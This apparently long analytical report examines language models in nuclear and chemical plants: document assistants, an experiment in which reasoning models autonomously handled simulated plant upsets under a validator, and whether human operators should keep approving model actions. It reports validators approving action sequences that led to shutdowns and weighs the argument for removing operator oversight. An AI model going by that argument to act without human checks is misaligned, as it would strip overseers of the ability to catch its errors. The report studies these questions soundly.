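The US nuclear industry has started by using language models to search and summarise documents. In November 2024 Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) announced that it would install Neutron Enterprise, made by the startup Atomic Canyon, at Diablo Canyon, its nuclear plant in California. The tool helps staff find and summarise technical documents. The Markup's *For the First Time, Artificial Intelligence is Being Used* reports that PG&E runs it on its own processors at the plant, without a cloud connection, so that sensitive files do not leave the site. The first users could search only public regulatory documents. PG&E planned to add the plant's own instructions and reports in the third quarter of 2025.

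Maureen Zawalick, a PG&E vice president, called Neutron a "copilot", not a "decision-maker". She estimated that staff spent about 15,000 hours a year searching for documents, roughly the work of seven or eight full-time employees, and expected Neutron to cut this sharply. PG&E's goal was to reduce searches from hours to seconds, according to *Nuclear Power for AI, AI for Nuclear Power* in Communications of the ACM. PG&E does not appear to have published how much time Neutron has saved.

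The person who asks Neutron a question has to check the answer. Neutron's summaries may be wrong, but they do not change the documents, which staff can still read. Trey Lauderdale, Atomic Canyon's chief executive, said workers could go back to their old ways of searching if the AI failed to find something. That is a good safeguard when a search finds nothing, but it is less useful when Neutron returns a relevant document and misses the newer one that replaced it, because the worker has no reason to keep looking.

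A state-appointed safety committee learned of the project from the media, made two fact-finding visits in December 2024 and January 2025, and had no safety concerns. But PG&E did not plan to have Neutron search the plant's own procedures until months after those visits. Tamara Kneese of the research organisation Data & Society accepted that document search could be useful but doubted that the plant would limit its use of AI to that.

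Language models came into wider use at US nuclear plants in August 2026, when Atomic Canyon launched the Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA). According to World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* (2026), one part answers questions using regulations, industry guidance and technical reports, and another searches for relevant past events by meaning as well as by keyword and takes follow-up questions about them. NIVA covers the industry's shared knowledge, while Neutron can connect to a plant's own procedures and maintenance history.

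Three industry bodies helped develop NIVA. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which promotes safety among plant owners, sponsored it. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) managed the project, and the Nuclear Energy Institute, a trade association, contributed expertise. The six-month pilot included plants owned by Constellation Energy, which runs 21 reactors. The developers have published no accuracy figures from it. Austin presented NIVA to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission for EPRI in March 2026. A note in the presentation, *Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA) Pilot Project* (Austin, 2026), warned that all the screenshots showed unverified output.

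EPRI has published an early result for a different document assistant, which answers questions about dismantling nuclear plants. Czeszumska (2026) reports in *AI in Action* that it answered 80 percent of test questions correctly or partly correctly. NIVA may do much better, but the figure shows why users need to open the cited sources. The figure also doesn't separate correct answers from partly correct ones, which can omit the exception that matters.

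Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026) quotes the magazine IEEE Spectrum as reporting that nearly all 94 US reactors had been offered AI that year and most had accepted. The magazine added that the language models from NIVA and a rival company, Nuclearn, "don't go anywhere near power plant operations". This is reassuring about the models' access to the controls, but the people who use them could still bring their answers into the control room.

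There are signs that operators at US nuclear plants might use language models. Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* reports that the tool, NIVA, should help plant operators find documents to improve decisions and problem-solving, although "operators" could mean the companies that own the plants. Employees at another company, Southern Nuclear, have built their own AI tools with Microsoft's Copilot. *AI at work* (Burkett, 2025) lists operations among the tools' uses, alongside maintenance and safety.

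### When a document search enters the control loop

Bye decides whether a tool belongs in the control loop by who uses it and for what purpose. An engineer might search old event reports to plan next month's maintenance, while an adviser in the control room might run the same search during a steam generator leak. The answer is the same, but in the control room it can influence the plant within minutes. Bye would also place the tool inside the loop if remote experts used it to adjust the plant.

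The table applies this argument to the three deployments.

| Tool and use | Who acts on the output | Time to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Port Arthur steam warning | Console operator | About 10 to 18 minutes |
| Port Arthur alarm guidance | Console operator | Sometimes seconds, but experts have reviewed the text |
| Genie's nightly review | Outage analyst | Usually hours |
| Genie's monitoring of live outages | Grid staff | Depends on how fast conditions change |
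| Neutron or NIVA in an office | Engineer | Hours or days |
| Neutron or NIVA during an upset | Control-room crew | Perhaps minutes |

Bye wants companies to establish how people will use a tool before setting its requirements and testing it with those users. A successful trial in an engineering office is therefore weak evidence that a crew can use the same assistant safely in an emergency. The requirements should also not depend on the technology inside the tool, so a company could not exempt a language model because it only searches documents.

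One way to make AI safer is what Bye calls confinement. Bye describes a chemical company that trained a machine-learning controller to keep a tank's level steady. Such a controller can have a fixed set of inputs and one output, so engineers can test it for that task, and a separate safety system can limit the harm if it fails. A document assistant is much harder to confine because people can ask it anything and repeat the answer to anyone in the plant.

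Offline work can also affect the plant later. Bye notes that maintenance can introduce hidden faults, which operators may discover only when they need the equipment. For example, an engineer who relied on a wrong AI summary could specify the wrong valve setting. Staff would have more chances to catch this mistake than they would during an upset, but the operator who found the fault might not know that an AI answer had contributed to it.

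Engineers have reviewed the plant's procedures, and crews know their colleagues and can ask how they know something. A language model's answer has neither advantage unless someone checks its sources. This difference matters because one could object that Bye's boundary is too broad, given that crews also consult manuals and telephone colleagues, and nobody treats every telephone call as a safety system.

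Keeping the assistant out of the control room also has a drawback. When two procedures conflicted at Indian Point, a quick search might have shown how another plant had handled the same problem. The reactor was stable, and managers had time to check the answer. The crew had no such time the evening before, when the water level fell for the second time. A blanket ban would prevent the useful search, but general permission would also let crews use the assistant when they have no time to check its answers.

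A plant could allow searches during an event if someone other than the person running the procedure opens the cited document and confirms that it is current and applicable. These checks would delay the answer, but the process would still be much faster than an unaided search. The published accounts of Neutron and NIVA do not cover whether control-room crews may use them during an upset. Assistants are now available to most US reactors, so plant owners should set a rule before a crew has to decide for itself.

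### NIVA's planned troubleshooting assistant

NIVA's next feature would bring it closer to operational decisions. In March 2026 Austin described a troubleshooting assistant, scheduled for the second quarter, that would help staff plan what to do about degraded equipment or systems. It was still in development in August, and Atomic Canyon was aiming for a pilot later in 2026. As of early December, there was no public report that the pilot had begun.

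Nuclear Engineering International gives the fullest description of the plan, though it doesn't give a source for every detail. A restricted group of power companies would test the assistant first. It would guide users step by step through a technical problem and suggest which parts might have failed, with citations for them to check before touching any equipment. The article refers to the users as both operators and engineers. Bye's argument implies that the intended users should be settled early, because an assistant for operators responding to an alarm needs different tests from one for engineers planning a repair.

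EPRI has its own troubleshooting chatbot, TroubleBot, which its members can use in a trial version. The user describes a problem and can upload drawings and manuals. TroubleBot returns a table of supporting and refuting evidence, with the document and page number for each reference. This is better for independence than a single diagnosis with supporting sources, because it gives the user reasons to doubt an explanation as well as to accept it. Czeszumska's presentation does not report whether people who use the table catch more errors.

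Nuclearn's Equipment AI combines sensor data, maintenance records and plant documents to help engineers diagnose alarms within minutes, according to the company's July announcement. *Nuclearn Launches Equipment AI for Real-Time Alarm Diagnosis and Insight* (Marlin, 2026), a post on a forum for nuclear workers, reproduces part of that announcement. The tool has no reported control over equipment. But because it diagnoses alarms from plant data, it is closer to operations than a search engine for regulations, even if its users are engineers.

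The measurements matter because citations can confirm only part of a diagnosis. Suppose a pump is losing pressure and an assistant blames a worn seal, citing a manual and reports of three similar events at other plants. The engineer can check all four documents and find that the assistant quoted them accurately. They show that a worn seal can cause this symptom, but a blocked inlet can cause it too. To find out which one is the cause here, the engineer has to check the seal for leakage and measure the pressure at the inlet.

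## A reasoning model that handled plant upsets without an operator

At the refinery, the grid operator and the nuclear plants, a person still takes the final action. *Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes* (Alhazmi, 2026) describes a system without that person. Alhazmi, who works for the chemical company SABIC in Saudi Arabia, put a *reasoning model* in charge of a simulated chemical plant during upsets. A reasoning model is a language model that works through intermediate steps before it answers. This one could act on the plant instead of only advising an operator.

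No operators took part, so the study cannot show how such a model would affect their independence. But the model did well enough that a company could reasonably question whether an operator needs to check it.

### What the model could do

The plant was the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulation based on a real chemical process. Control engineers have used the simulation as a shared test since the 1990s. Its reactor, separator and stripper feed one another, so a change in one vessel soon affects the rest. The plant shuts down automatically if the reactor's pressure or temperature gets too high, or if the level in any of the three vessels leaves its permitted range.

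Basic automatic controllers ran the plant throughout, and the model could not move valves directly. It could change nine of the controllers' targets within fixed ranges, or start one of four procedures that engineers had approved beforehand, such as cutting production by a quarter. It could also switch on two sets of protective controls that the basic system leaves off. The *composition trims* correct the mix of reactants, and the *override loops* cut production as the plant nears a limit. The model's only other options were to do nothing or to order a shutdown, which counted as a failure.

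A separate program, the *validator*, checked every proposal against fixed limits. For changes to targets or protective controls, it also simulated the next six hours with and without the action. It rejected an action if the simulation predicted that the action would cause a shutdown or bring one forward by more than six minutes. The model could then revise its proposal once.

*A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) explains that fixed rules and simulations catch different mistakes. Fixed rules need almost no computation and can catch an action that names equipment the plant does not have. But only a simulation can show that the plant will never reach a new temperature target because its cooling is already at full capacity.

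### One decision, from alarm to action

In one episode, a disturbance changed the mix of reactants entering the plant. The reactor-pressure alarm sounded 2.9 hours into the run and triggered a call to the model.

Software first summarized the raw measurements, listing the alarm, the margin to each limit, the time left before the plant would reach each limit, and any inconsistent readings. It also forecast what would happen if nobody acted. The model could test an action in a simulator before proposing it, and here it tested the composition trims. It then diagnosed a change in reactant composition, one of twelve diagnoses it could choose from, and proposed a single action, switching the trims on.

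The validator confirmed that the model was allowed to do this and ran its own simulations. The trims came on at 2.95 hours, three minutes after the alarm. The model later cut production and adjusted the reactor level, and the plant ran for the full 48 hours. Under basic control, the same disturbance shut the plant down after about six hours.

An operator who had to approve the first action would therefore have had up to three hours to check it, although a late correction might have worked less well. The check would have been worth making because the simulator used only an estimate of the disturbance, so an action that passed in simulation could still fail in the real plant.

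### Thirty-nine episodes

Alhazmi ran 13 scenarios three times each, with different measurement noise. Five scenarios needed no intervention, five led to a shutdown under basic control, and three changed the desired product mix more than basic control could follow.

| Who supervised the plant | Episodes within hard limits | Right cause named at least once | Cost per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (basic control) | 24 of 39 | – | – |
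| Nobody (both protective controls always on) | 39 of 39 | – | – |
| Claude Sonnet-5, high reasoning effort | 39 of 39 | 85% | $2.32 |
| Claude Sonnet-5, low reasoning effort | 38 of 39 | 82% | $1.31 |
| GLM-5.2 | 37 of 39 | 77% | $0.67 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 39 of 39 | 74% | $0.07 |

These are general-purpose models, and Alhazmi gave them no training or worked examples for the task. The best result matched that of the protective controls engineers had designed for this plant. Sonnet-5 at high effort was also more cautious than those controls, running the reactant feed about 19 percent lower in the 15 episodes that would otherwise have ended in a shutdown.

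A model with a perfect score over 39 episodes could still fail in others. A model that fails in 7 percent of episodes has about a 6 percent chance of completing 39 in a row without a failure. The 39 episodes also included three runs of each scenario that differed only in noise. To show a failure rate as low as one in a million, the level Bye associates with nuclear process control, Alhazmi would have needed about three million episodes without a failure.

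The cheapest model kept the plant within limits every time, but in about a quarter of the episodes it never named the right cause. Keeping the plant within limits is therefore weak evidence that an operator can trust the model's diagnosis.

### The upsets that the models made worse

Three of the 156 episodes with a model in charge ended in a shutdown. In the first, the reactant mix changed while the plant was producing more than usual. Sonnet-5 at low effort attributed the upset to a sticking valve. It switched on the override loops and kept changing targets, but the disturbance persisted until the stripper overfilled, which shut the plant down at 11.6 hours. At high effort, the same model identified the reactant problem, switched on the trims and cut production in stages, and the plant kept running.

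Alhazmi attributes the difference to reasoning effort. That is plausible, but a model's answers also vary by chance, and Alhazmi did not repeat the runs to see whether low effort would fail again.

GLM-5.2 caused the other two shutdowns. In one, it intervened in a disturbance that would have corrected itself and drained the stripper. In the other, it diagnosed the problem correctly but then abandoned that diagnosis.

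The validator had approved every action that led to these failures. It checked each action separately, but the problems built up over several actions. An operator who approved them one at a time could easily make the same mistake. An operator who was following the plant would have had a better chance of noticing the problem, because the level kept rising despite repeated corrections. They could also have tested the sticking-valve diagnosis by comparing the valve's commanded position with the flow through it.

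### A rule table did as well

Alhazmi also tried a fixed table of rules based on ordinary alarm practice, such as cutting production when pressure becomes critical. With the same summary and available actions as the language model, the table kept the plant within limits just as well. For these upsets, a company would need neither a language model nor an operator to prevent a shutdown. Vyas and colleagues advise against using a language model where rules already cover the problem.

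The model's advantage was in diagnosis. It named the cause in all 15 episodes that led to a shutdown under basic control, while the rule table did so in two. Alhazmi counted an episode as correct for either one if the right answer appeared at any point. But the model could give up to 12 answers in an episode, and 12 random picks from the list of twelve causes would include the right one about 65 percent of the time. The model was probably doing much more than guessing, but its final diagnosis was right in fewer episodes than this scoring counts as correct. An operator has to judge the diagnosis currently on the screen without knowing whether a better one will follow.

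The 15 episodes also covered only five scenarios, four of which involved the same reactant disturbance, either alone, with a second fault, at lower severity or at higher production. Switching on controls that engineers had already built could solve all five.

The model also depended heavily on its summary. In one scenario the plant had to change its product mix, and the summary listed the target and the measured value side by side. The model did nothing in all three runs, and the product stayed about 14 percentage points off target. When Alhazmi added a line stating the difference between them, the model corrected the mix every time. An operator who read only that summary could also miss the problem.

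Finally, the models intervened in 42 of the 60 episodes that needed no action, and 41 of these interventions did no serious harm. Operators who had to approve such interventions would get a lot of practice approving changes that turn out fine.

### How much the checks contributed

Alhazmi reran the 39 episodes with Sonnet-5 at high effort, first without the validator's simulation and then without the validator. The plant stayed within limits every time. This suggests that the good results came from the model's own decisions, although it could still choose only from the permitted actions.

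Checks mattered more in a study with smaller models. In *OperAItor*, Vyas and Mercangöz (2026) simulated a reactor and distillation column that make acetone, with 20 combinations of faults. Without a model, 18 of them stopped the plant. They compared five ways of checking a model's proposals. The table shows how many of the 20 scenarios still stopped the plant.

| Check on each proposal | GPT-5 nano, deciding repeatedly | GPT-5 nano, deciding only on new events | Llama 3.2 3B, deciding only on new events |
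|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond valid commands | 9 | 7 | 13 |
| Second opinion from the same model | 11 | 6 | 15 |
| Simulation | 5 | 7 | 12 |
| Rules on evidence and authority | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| Rules and simulation | 6 | 7 | 9 |

Two other models had seven or eight stops with every check. The researchers ran each combination only once, so small differences may be due to chance. The rules helped the weakest model most, though perhaps partly because they made it fill in a structured record. When a pump failed, that model did nothing without the rules but started the spare with them.

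A plausible action can do harm if it isn't checked. In one case, a drum was leaking, and GPT-5 nano lowered the drum's target level, which drew out more liquid. The plant stopped after about 23 minutes, when it would have run for 46 if the model had done nothing. A simulation-based check led to a different action that kept the plant running.

The second opinion did badly in two of the three columns. It came from the same model that had proposed the action, so it could easily repeat the original mistake. An operator who only read the model's reasons might make the same mistake.

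### The case for removing the operator

If a model is right more often than the operator, the operator's corrections may do more harm than good. The best evidence is *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which combined the results of 106 experiments. Where the AI alone did better than people alone, the two together did about half a standard deviation worse than the AI alone. Where people alone did better, the combination beat both.

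In one set of experiments, the AI was 73 percent accurate at each of two tasks. People's accuracy at spotting fake hotel reviews was 55 percent alone and 69 percent with the AI. Their accuracy at identifying birds was 81 percent alone and 90 percent with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to overrule the AI.

In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* gives some reasons for the harmful corrections. People who are responsible for a decision want to contribute something to it, and they tend to underestimate how accurate the AI is. According to the article, the loss will probably grow as AI improves.

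A little arithmetic shows why. Let *e* again be the share of advice that is wrong and *m* the share of errors that a check misses, and let *f* be the share of correct advice that the operator wrongly overrules. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, checking everything helps only when

*f* < *e* × (1 − *m*) / (1 − *e*).

If the advice is wrong 2 percent of the time and the operator's checks miss 10 percent of errors, the operator can wrongly overrule up to 1.8 percent of correct advice before the checks cause more errors than they prevent. If the model improves until it is wrong only 0.1 percent of the time, that limit falls to 0.09 percent, which few people could meet.

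Checking also takes time. In the simulated acetone plant, one pump failure led to a stop within seven minutes. But a simple automatic rule could start the spare pump, so this case supports conventional automation more than it supports running a language model without an operator.

### Why better models are harder to check

The same improvement makes it harder for operators to keep checking. Suppose a crew receives 500 pieces of advice a year. If one in 50 is wrong, the crew sees ten errors a year and learns what errors look like. If one in 5,000 is wrong, it sees one error every ten years. Each check takes as long as before but is a hundred times less likely to find an error, so operators have good reason to check less, as people tend to do with reliable aids.

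The errors that remain may also be harder to recognise, since developers tend to fix the obvious ones first. An operator then needs more skill to catch them, despite having had less practice.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that people lose the ability to engage with systems that rarely need their input. Users who must approve one step after another stop paying close attention to what they approve. This is a position paper, and many of its examples come from software developers supervising coding agents. But control-room operators would face the same problem, with longer gaps between errors.

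Operator approval could therefore slow the model down and sometimes block good actions while catching few of the bad ones, even if the company required a signature for every action.

### The case for keeping the operator

The argument for removing the operator assumes that the model handles plant upsets better, which nobody has shown. Alhazmi compared the models with automatic controls and rules but tested no human operators. Vaccaro and colleagues combined experiments from 2020 to 2023, none of which involved control rooms. People in the review and bird tasks judged the same text or picture as the AI, but an operator can also call a colleague in the plant or check a reading that the model's summary leaves out.

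The two kinds of mistake are also rarely equally harmful. If following wrong advice does a hundred times as much harm as rejecting good advice, the operator with the better model can wrongly overrule about 9 percent of correct advice and still be worth having, which is far more achievable than the limit when both mistakes are equally harmful. The ratio will vary by plant, because a rejected action can end in a shutdown, and many accidents happen while plants are stopping or restarting.

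Bye gives a more general reason to keep human operators, which is that some of the designers' assumptions will turn out to be false and events will occur that they did not foresee. Bye's example is the Boeing 737 MAX, whose two fatal crashes followed from a design that relied on automation without properly considering the pilots. Alhazmi's experiment did not test unforeseen events of this kind, because every upset had a solution among the permitted actions.

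In four of the acetone plant scenarios, the column lost much of its cooling, and Vyas and Mercangöz found no single permitted action that would keep the plant within limits. A combination of actions might have worked. Otherwise, the right response was to call for help from a person, who could take actions that were not on the list, such as sending someone to repair the cooling.

Designers often plan for this kind of handover. In *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2025), a cautious fallback program or a human operator takes over when the model runs out of attempts. The operator then gets only the problems the model could not solve, with less time left to solve them, as Bainbridge warned. Bye also doubts that people can step in after a long time only watching. Unforeseen events are a good reason to want a capable operator, but that does not mean the operator will still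 be capable.

Bye would accept full autonomy where the worst possible accident is tolerable, for example at a very remote plant, but expects ordinary plants to keep some human oversight. It makes sense to let tested automatic controls handle upsets that a company understands well without waiting for approval. The operator can then spend that time watching the plant, and would have a fair chance of noticing that a vessel keeps filling while the model is still correcting for a sticking valve.

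## How to show an operator that advice may be wrong

Even an operator who follows the plant closely needs some sign that a diagnosis should be checked. Cho and Lee (2026), in *Cognitive-Based State Diagnosis Module for Operator Decision Support in Nuclear Power Plants*, point out that most work on AI diagnosis has aimed at accuracy and treated the result as a single answer. They designed a display that also lets operators question the answer, but have not yet tested it with operators. The evidence on the display's separate elements comes from pilots, industrial managers and members of the public, not control-room crews.

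### A diagnosis display for a nuclear control room

The display helps a crew decide which abnormal operating procedure to enter, if any. These procedures cover faults that have not yet caused a *trip*, or automatic shutdown. When the software detects an abnormal condition, a button lights up on the plant's ordinary screens, and the operator presses it to open the display. A yellow panel shows the most likely condition and its procedure. The operator can select any item on the display to see the live readings and trend graphs behind it without changing screens.

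| Item | When the operator sees it |
|---|---|
| Plant state and alarms | Always |
| Most likely diagnosis | Always |
| Whether the procedure's entry conditions are met | Always, as a true-or-false table |
| Time left before a trip | Always, with the variables behind it on request |
| Systems that contributed most to the diagnosis | Always, in red, orange or yellow on a plant diagram |
| Other possible diagnoses, with confidence levels | On request |
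| Live values and trends | On request |
| Sensor faults | Only when the software finds one |

Cho and Lee describe the trip time and the contributing systems as information available on request, but their layout gives each its own panel. The layout seems better, at least for the trip time, because operators need to know how long they have before they can decide how much to check.

The weak point is the row for other diagnoses. Cho and Lee want to avoid presenting a single confirmed answer, yet operators see only one answer until they ask for more, and a button beside it leads straight to the procedure. Complacent operators most need to see the alternatives but are the least likely to open the list. The designers could keep the second candidate in view whenever it is close to the first, though this would make the panel slightly busier.

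The rule for sensor faults has a similar problem. If nothing appears, the operator can't tell whether the sensors are working or the software has missed a fault. A short line giving the time of the last sensor check would at least show the operator that the check had run.

### A falling level with three explanations

Suppose the pressurizer level reading starts to fall, and the software estimates a 60 percent chance of a leak, a 30 percent chance of a failed level transmitter, and a 10 percent chance of another cause, such as water shrinking as it cools. The yellow panel would show a leak. An operator who saw only that would not know that there was a 40 percent chance of another cause, or that the most likely alternative was a faulty instrument.

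Several plausible checks do not help. The trend graph for the same transmitter falls in all three cases. Operators would expect the flow of water into the reactor circuit to rise during a leak, but if the automatic level controller uses the faulty transmitter, it will add water whether or not there is a leak.

A second level transmitter that shares no parts with the first separates the two main candidates much better. Assume that it would also fall in 95 percent of leaks, in 2 percent of cases where the first transmitter has failed, and in half of the other cases. The chance of a leak after seeing it fall is then

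0.60 × 0.95 / (0.60 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.02 + 0.10 × 0.50) = 0.91.

| Cause | Before the check | Second transmitter also falls | Second transmitter does not fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leak | 60% | 91% | 8% |
| Failed transmitter | 30% | 1% | 79% |
| Other | 10% | 8% | 13% |

One glance at the second transmitter is almost enough to confirm or rule out the software's advice, provided the software did not already use that reading to reach its 60 percent. If it did, the operator would be counting the same evidence twice, although the glance would still show whether the software had read the instrument correctly. A display should therefore list the readings the software used for each percentage.

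The coloured plant diagram would not help much here. The pressurizer would probably be red whether its level reading was true or false, because the reading contributed heavily to the diagnosis either way. Bye's distinction between two kinds of transparency explains why. *Seeing-into* transparency is meant to show how the automation works internally, while *seeing-through* transparency gives the user the reasons for its conclusion. The diagram is closer to the former, as it shows which inputs influenced the software's answer. The table of entry conditions is closer to the latter because the operator can compare each line with the plant.

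Language models may be a poor source of alternative diagnoses. Managed Healthcare Executive's *Overcoming the overconfidence problem* (2026) reports that several models did well on the final diagnosis in 29 medical cases but poorly at making and maintaining a broad list of possibilities. If plant diagnosis is similar, a model could correctly identify a leak most of the time but leave a failed transmitter off its list when that was the actual fault.

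### Where the percentages come from

The simplest way to get a confidence figure from a language model is to ask for one. The model then generates a figure such as "60 percent" in the same way as the rest of its answer, so the figure may have little connection with how often such answers are right.

Engineers can also estimate a language model's confidence from the probability it assigns to each possible next word or part of a word. If the possible answers are labelled A, B and C, software can read off the probability of each label. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) cites research in which this method gave more accurate confidence estimates than asking the model how confident it is. The method requires access to the model's internal probabilities.

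Asking the model the same question many times gives a confidence estimate without such access. If seven of ten answers are "leak", the confidence is 70 percent. This exposes answers that vary by chance, but a model can also be wrong consistently. When Alhazmi's summary of the simulated chemical plant did not spell out that the product mix was off target, the model overlooked the problem in all three runs, so repeating the question would have produced full agreement on the wrong answer.

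Finally, a separate diagnostic program can calculate the probabilities from plant data, and the language model can report them. The recommender in the simulated formaldehyde plant used such a program. These programs cover only what their designers included, so the 10 percent for "other" in the pressurizer example would be the hardest figure to justify.

### Testing whether 60 percent means 60 percent

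Whatever the method, someone has to check its calibration. The usual way is to sort past diagnoses into bins by confidence and calculate the share of each bin that was right. This invented example has 100 diagnoses.

| Stated confidence | Diagnoses | Correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50 | 40 (80%) | 20 points |
| 90% | 50 | 35 (70%) | 20 points |

The average confidence is 75 percent and so is the overall accuracy, so a supplier could report a perfect match. But the operator would be too suspicious of the first group and far too trusting of the second. The *expected calibration error* avoids this by averaging the gaps without regard to direction:

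ECE = Σ (*n*ₘ / *N*) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|,

where *n*ₘ is the number of diagnoses in bin *m* and *N* is the total. Here it is 20 percentage points.

In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models to state their confidence on six sets of questions. Average confidence was 88 percent, but only 79 percent of the answers were correct. The models were underconfident on easy questions and most overconfident on hard ones. When they had to guess a person's age at death to within a year, their average stated confidence was 34.2 percent, but the true chance of success was 9.6 percent.

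That pattern is a concern for control rooms, where operators most need an accurate figure during unusual upsets. However, the models date from 2024 and 2025, and the more advanced ones did much better. On the age-at-death questions, the calibration error averaged about 4 points for reasoning models and 15 for the others. Current models may have improved further. A plant would still need to test its chosen model on faults from that plant, because good calibration on general questions may not carry over.

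Real plants would produce too few cases to check a model's stated confidence quickly. Suppose engineers want to know, to within 10 percentage points, how often diagnoses with 60 percent confidence are right. They need about 92 such diagnoses (1.96² × 0.6 × 0.4 / 0.1²). If each of the 94 US reactors produced one every ten years, the fleet would take about ten years to produce 92, and the supplier would have replaced the model by then. Simulators can supply cases much faster, but Cho and Lee warn that diagnostic models trained on simulator data can perform worse on data from a real plant. Their calibration could suffer for the same reason.

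Even perfect calibration would not close the gap that Bye describes between 94 percent accuracy and nuclear failure rates of one in a million. To reach that rate, operators would have to miss no more than one in every 60,000 wrong diagnoses, and no display will make people that careful. A display can only help the crew catch more of the 6 percent of diagnoses that are wrong.

As well as being calibrated, a useful system has to assign lower confidence to its wrong answers than to its right ones. A system that is right 79 percent of the time and always states 79 percent confidence is perfectly calibrated, but the operator can't use its figures to decide which diagnoses to check.

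### What people do when they see doubt

Steyvers and colleagues measured how well people can tell a language model's right answers from its wrong ones by reading its explanations. The 301 participants, who were members of the public, saw questions with answers and explanations from three older models, and estimated the chance that each answer was correct.

The researchers scored these estimates by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgement gives 1. The models' internal probabilities scored between 0.75 and 0.78. The readers scored only about 0.59 to 0.60, so the explanations conveyed little of the models' internal information about reliability.

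Longer explanations made people more confident in the model's answers but no better at judging which were right. People judged more accurately when the opening words, from "I am not sure" to "I am sure", matched the model's internal confidence. The researchers found this by selecting the matching cases from an experiment in which people had seen all three wordings; they did not test a finished system. Participants' own answers did not improve, probably because few of them knew the subject. When they rejected the model's answer, they were right 33 percent of the time, while the model was right on 39 percent of the same questions.

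Expressions of uncertainty may help more when people can check other sources. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 participants eight medical questions. Most participants saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, and all could consult any other source. When some of the AI's answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less often and got more questions right. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects that were not statistically significant. An exploratory analysis suggested that people got more questions right because they followed fewer of the AI's wrong answers, although they still followed some.

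However, the AI was wrong half the time, and the researchers attached the doubtful phrases at random. In those conditions, almost anything that makes people check more will help. If a plant's aid were wrong 2 percent of the time and expressed doubt at random, 98 percent of the doubtful answers would be correct, so its expressions of doubt would need to track its real errors to be useful.

The wording of an answer also strongly affects how often people rely on it. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured this for several opening phrases. People relied on the answer 4 percent of the time when it began with "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 68 percent with "I'm fairly sure it's" and 92 percent with "I'm completely sure it's". But the rate was 52 percent for "I'm pretty sure" and 84 percent for "I'm pretty confident", although few speakers would intend such a difference. Every figure is a multiple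 of four, which suggests about 25 responses per phrase, so smaller differences may be chance. A plant could avoid the problem by using a short, fixed set of phrases, each with its percentage beside it.

An aid's confidence can also change as evidence comes in. McGuirl and Sarter's 2006 paper, *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, reports a test of a display of changing confidence with pilots who used an aid for detecting and handling ice on the aircraft. McGuirl and Sarter argue that an overall reliability figure makes it hard to decide whether to follow the advice in a particular case. Pilots who saw the aid's current confidence and how it had recently changed matched their trust to its performance better than those who knew only its overall reliability.

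Of these experiments, this one is the closest to a control room, because the participants were professionals who had their own instruments and worked in a changing situation. In the pressurizer example, a fall in the probability of a leak from 60 to 45 percent over two minutes would warn a crew that had already settled on a leak. Cho and Lee's display has trend graphs for plant variables, so adding one for confidence would be a small change.

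### Letting a physical model diagnose and a language model explain

The diagnosis can come from a tool other than the language model. *Integrating LLMs for Explainable Fault Diagnosis in Complex Systems* (Dave, Nguyen and Vilim, 2024) describes a system at Argonne National Laboratory in the US where a physics-based tool called PRO-AID finds the fault and GPT-4 explains it.

PRO-AID contains equations that a healthy plant must satisfy. In a heat exchanger, for example, the hot side should lose as much heat as the cold side gains. The difference between the two sides of an equation is its *residual*. If a residual clearly differs from zero, a component or sensor in that equation is faulty. The equations cover different combinations of sensors and components, so the pattern of residuals can point to one fault. A program called the symbolic engine then gives GPT-4 the diagnosis and the data behind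 it, and the operator can ask questions.

Staff at a liquid-sodium test loop simulated a fault by adding 10 °C to one temperature sensor's reading. About a minute later, five residuals moved away from zero in a pattern that matched only a fault in that sensor. GPT-4 named the fault and listed the sensors involved. When asked why other faults had been ruled out, it explained that each would have produced a different pattern. This is an example of seeing-through transparency, because an operator can check the listed sensors and follow the logic without knowing how GPT-4 works.

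GPT-4's explanations were less convincing when it interpreted the sensor data itself. It cited a fall in spectral entropy, a measure of how evenly a signal is spread across frequencies, as a possible sign of trouble in the faulty sensor. It also reported a fall in the same measure for a healthy sensor, but concluded that this sensor was working normally. Both conclusions were right, but an operator could not have reached them from that evidence alone.

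The demonstration covered one fault and did not measure how operators used the explanations. Enlit World's *New AI tool could change how nuclear plant workers solve problems* adds that PRO-AID gives a probability for each possible fault, which would suit a list of candidates like Cho and Lee's. The article also quotes a press release in which the laboratory credits the symbolic engine with eliminating hallucinations. That claim is too strong, because the engine controls what information GPT-4 receives, but GPT-4 can still describe it wrongly.

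*An AI-Driven Thermal-Fluid Testbed for Advanced Small Modular Reactors* (2025) takes the opposite approach. On this heated test rig, GPT-4o receives current measurements and answers questions such as whether it is safe to increase reactor power. The software calculates basic figures such as total power, but GPT-4o makes the judgement. The operator has no separate diagnosis on the screen to compare with GPT-4o's answer.

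The best evidence for dividing the work as Argonne does comes from *When LLMs Sit Above Diagnostic Tools* (Kim, 2026), an independent researcher's test of seven recent models. The test used 150 runs of the Tennessee Eastman process, the simulated chemical plant that Alhazmi's models controlled. Each model diagnosed the faults alone, then again after seeing the answer from a small statistical tool trained for the task.

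| Source of the diagnosis | Correct |
|---|---|
| Language model alone | 64.7% |
| Language model with the tool's answer | 77.4% |
| Tool alone | 83.3% |
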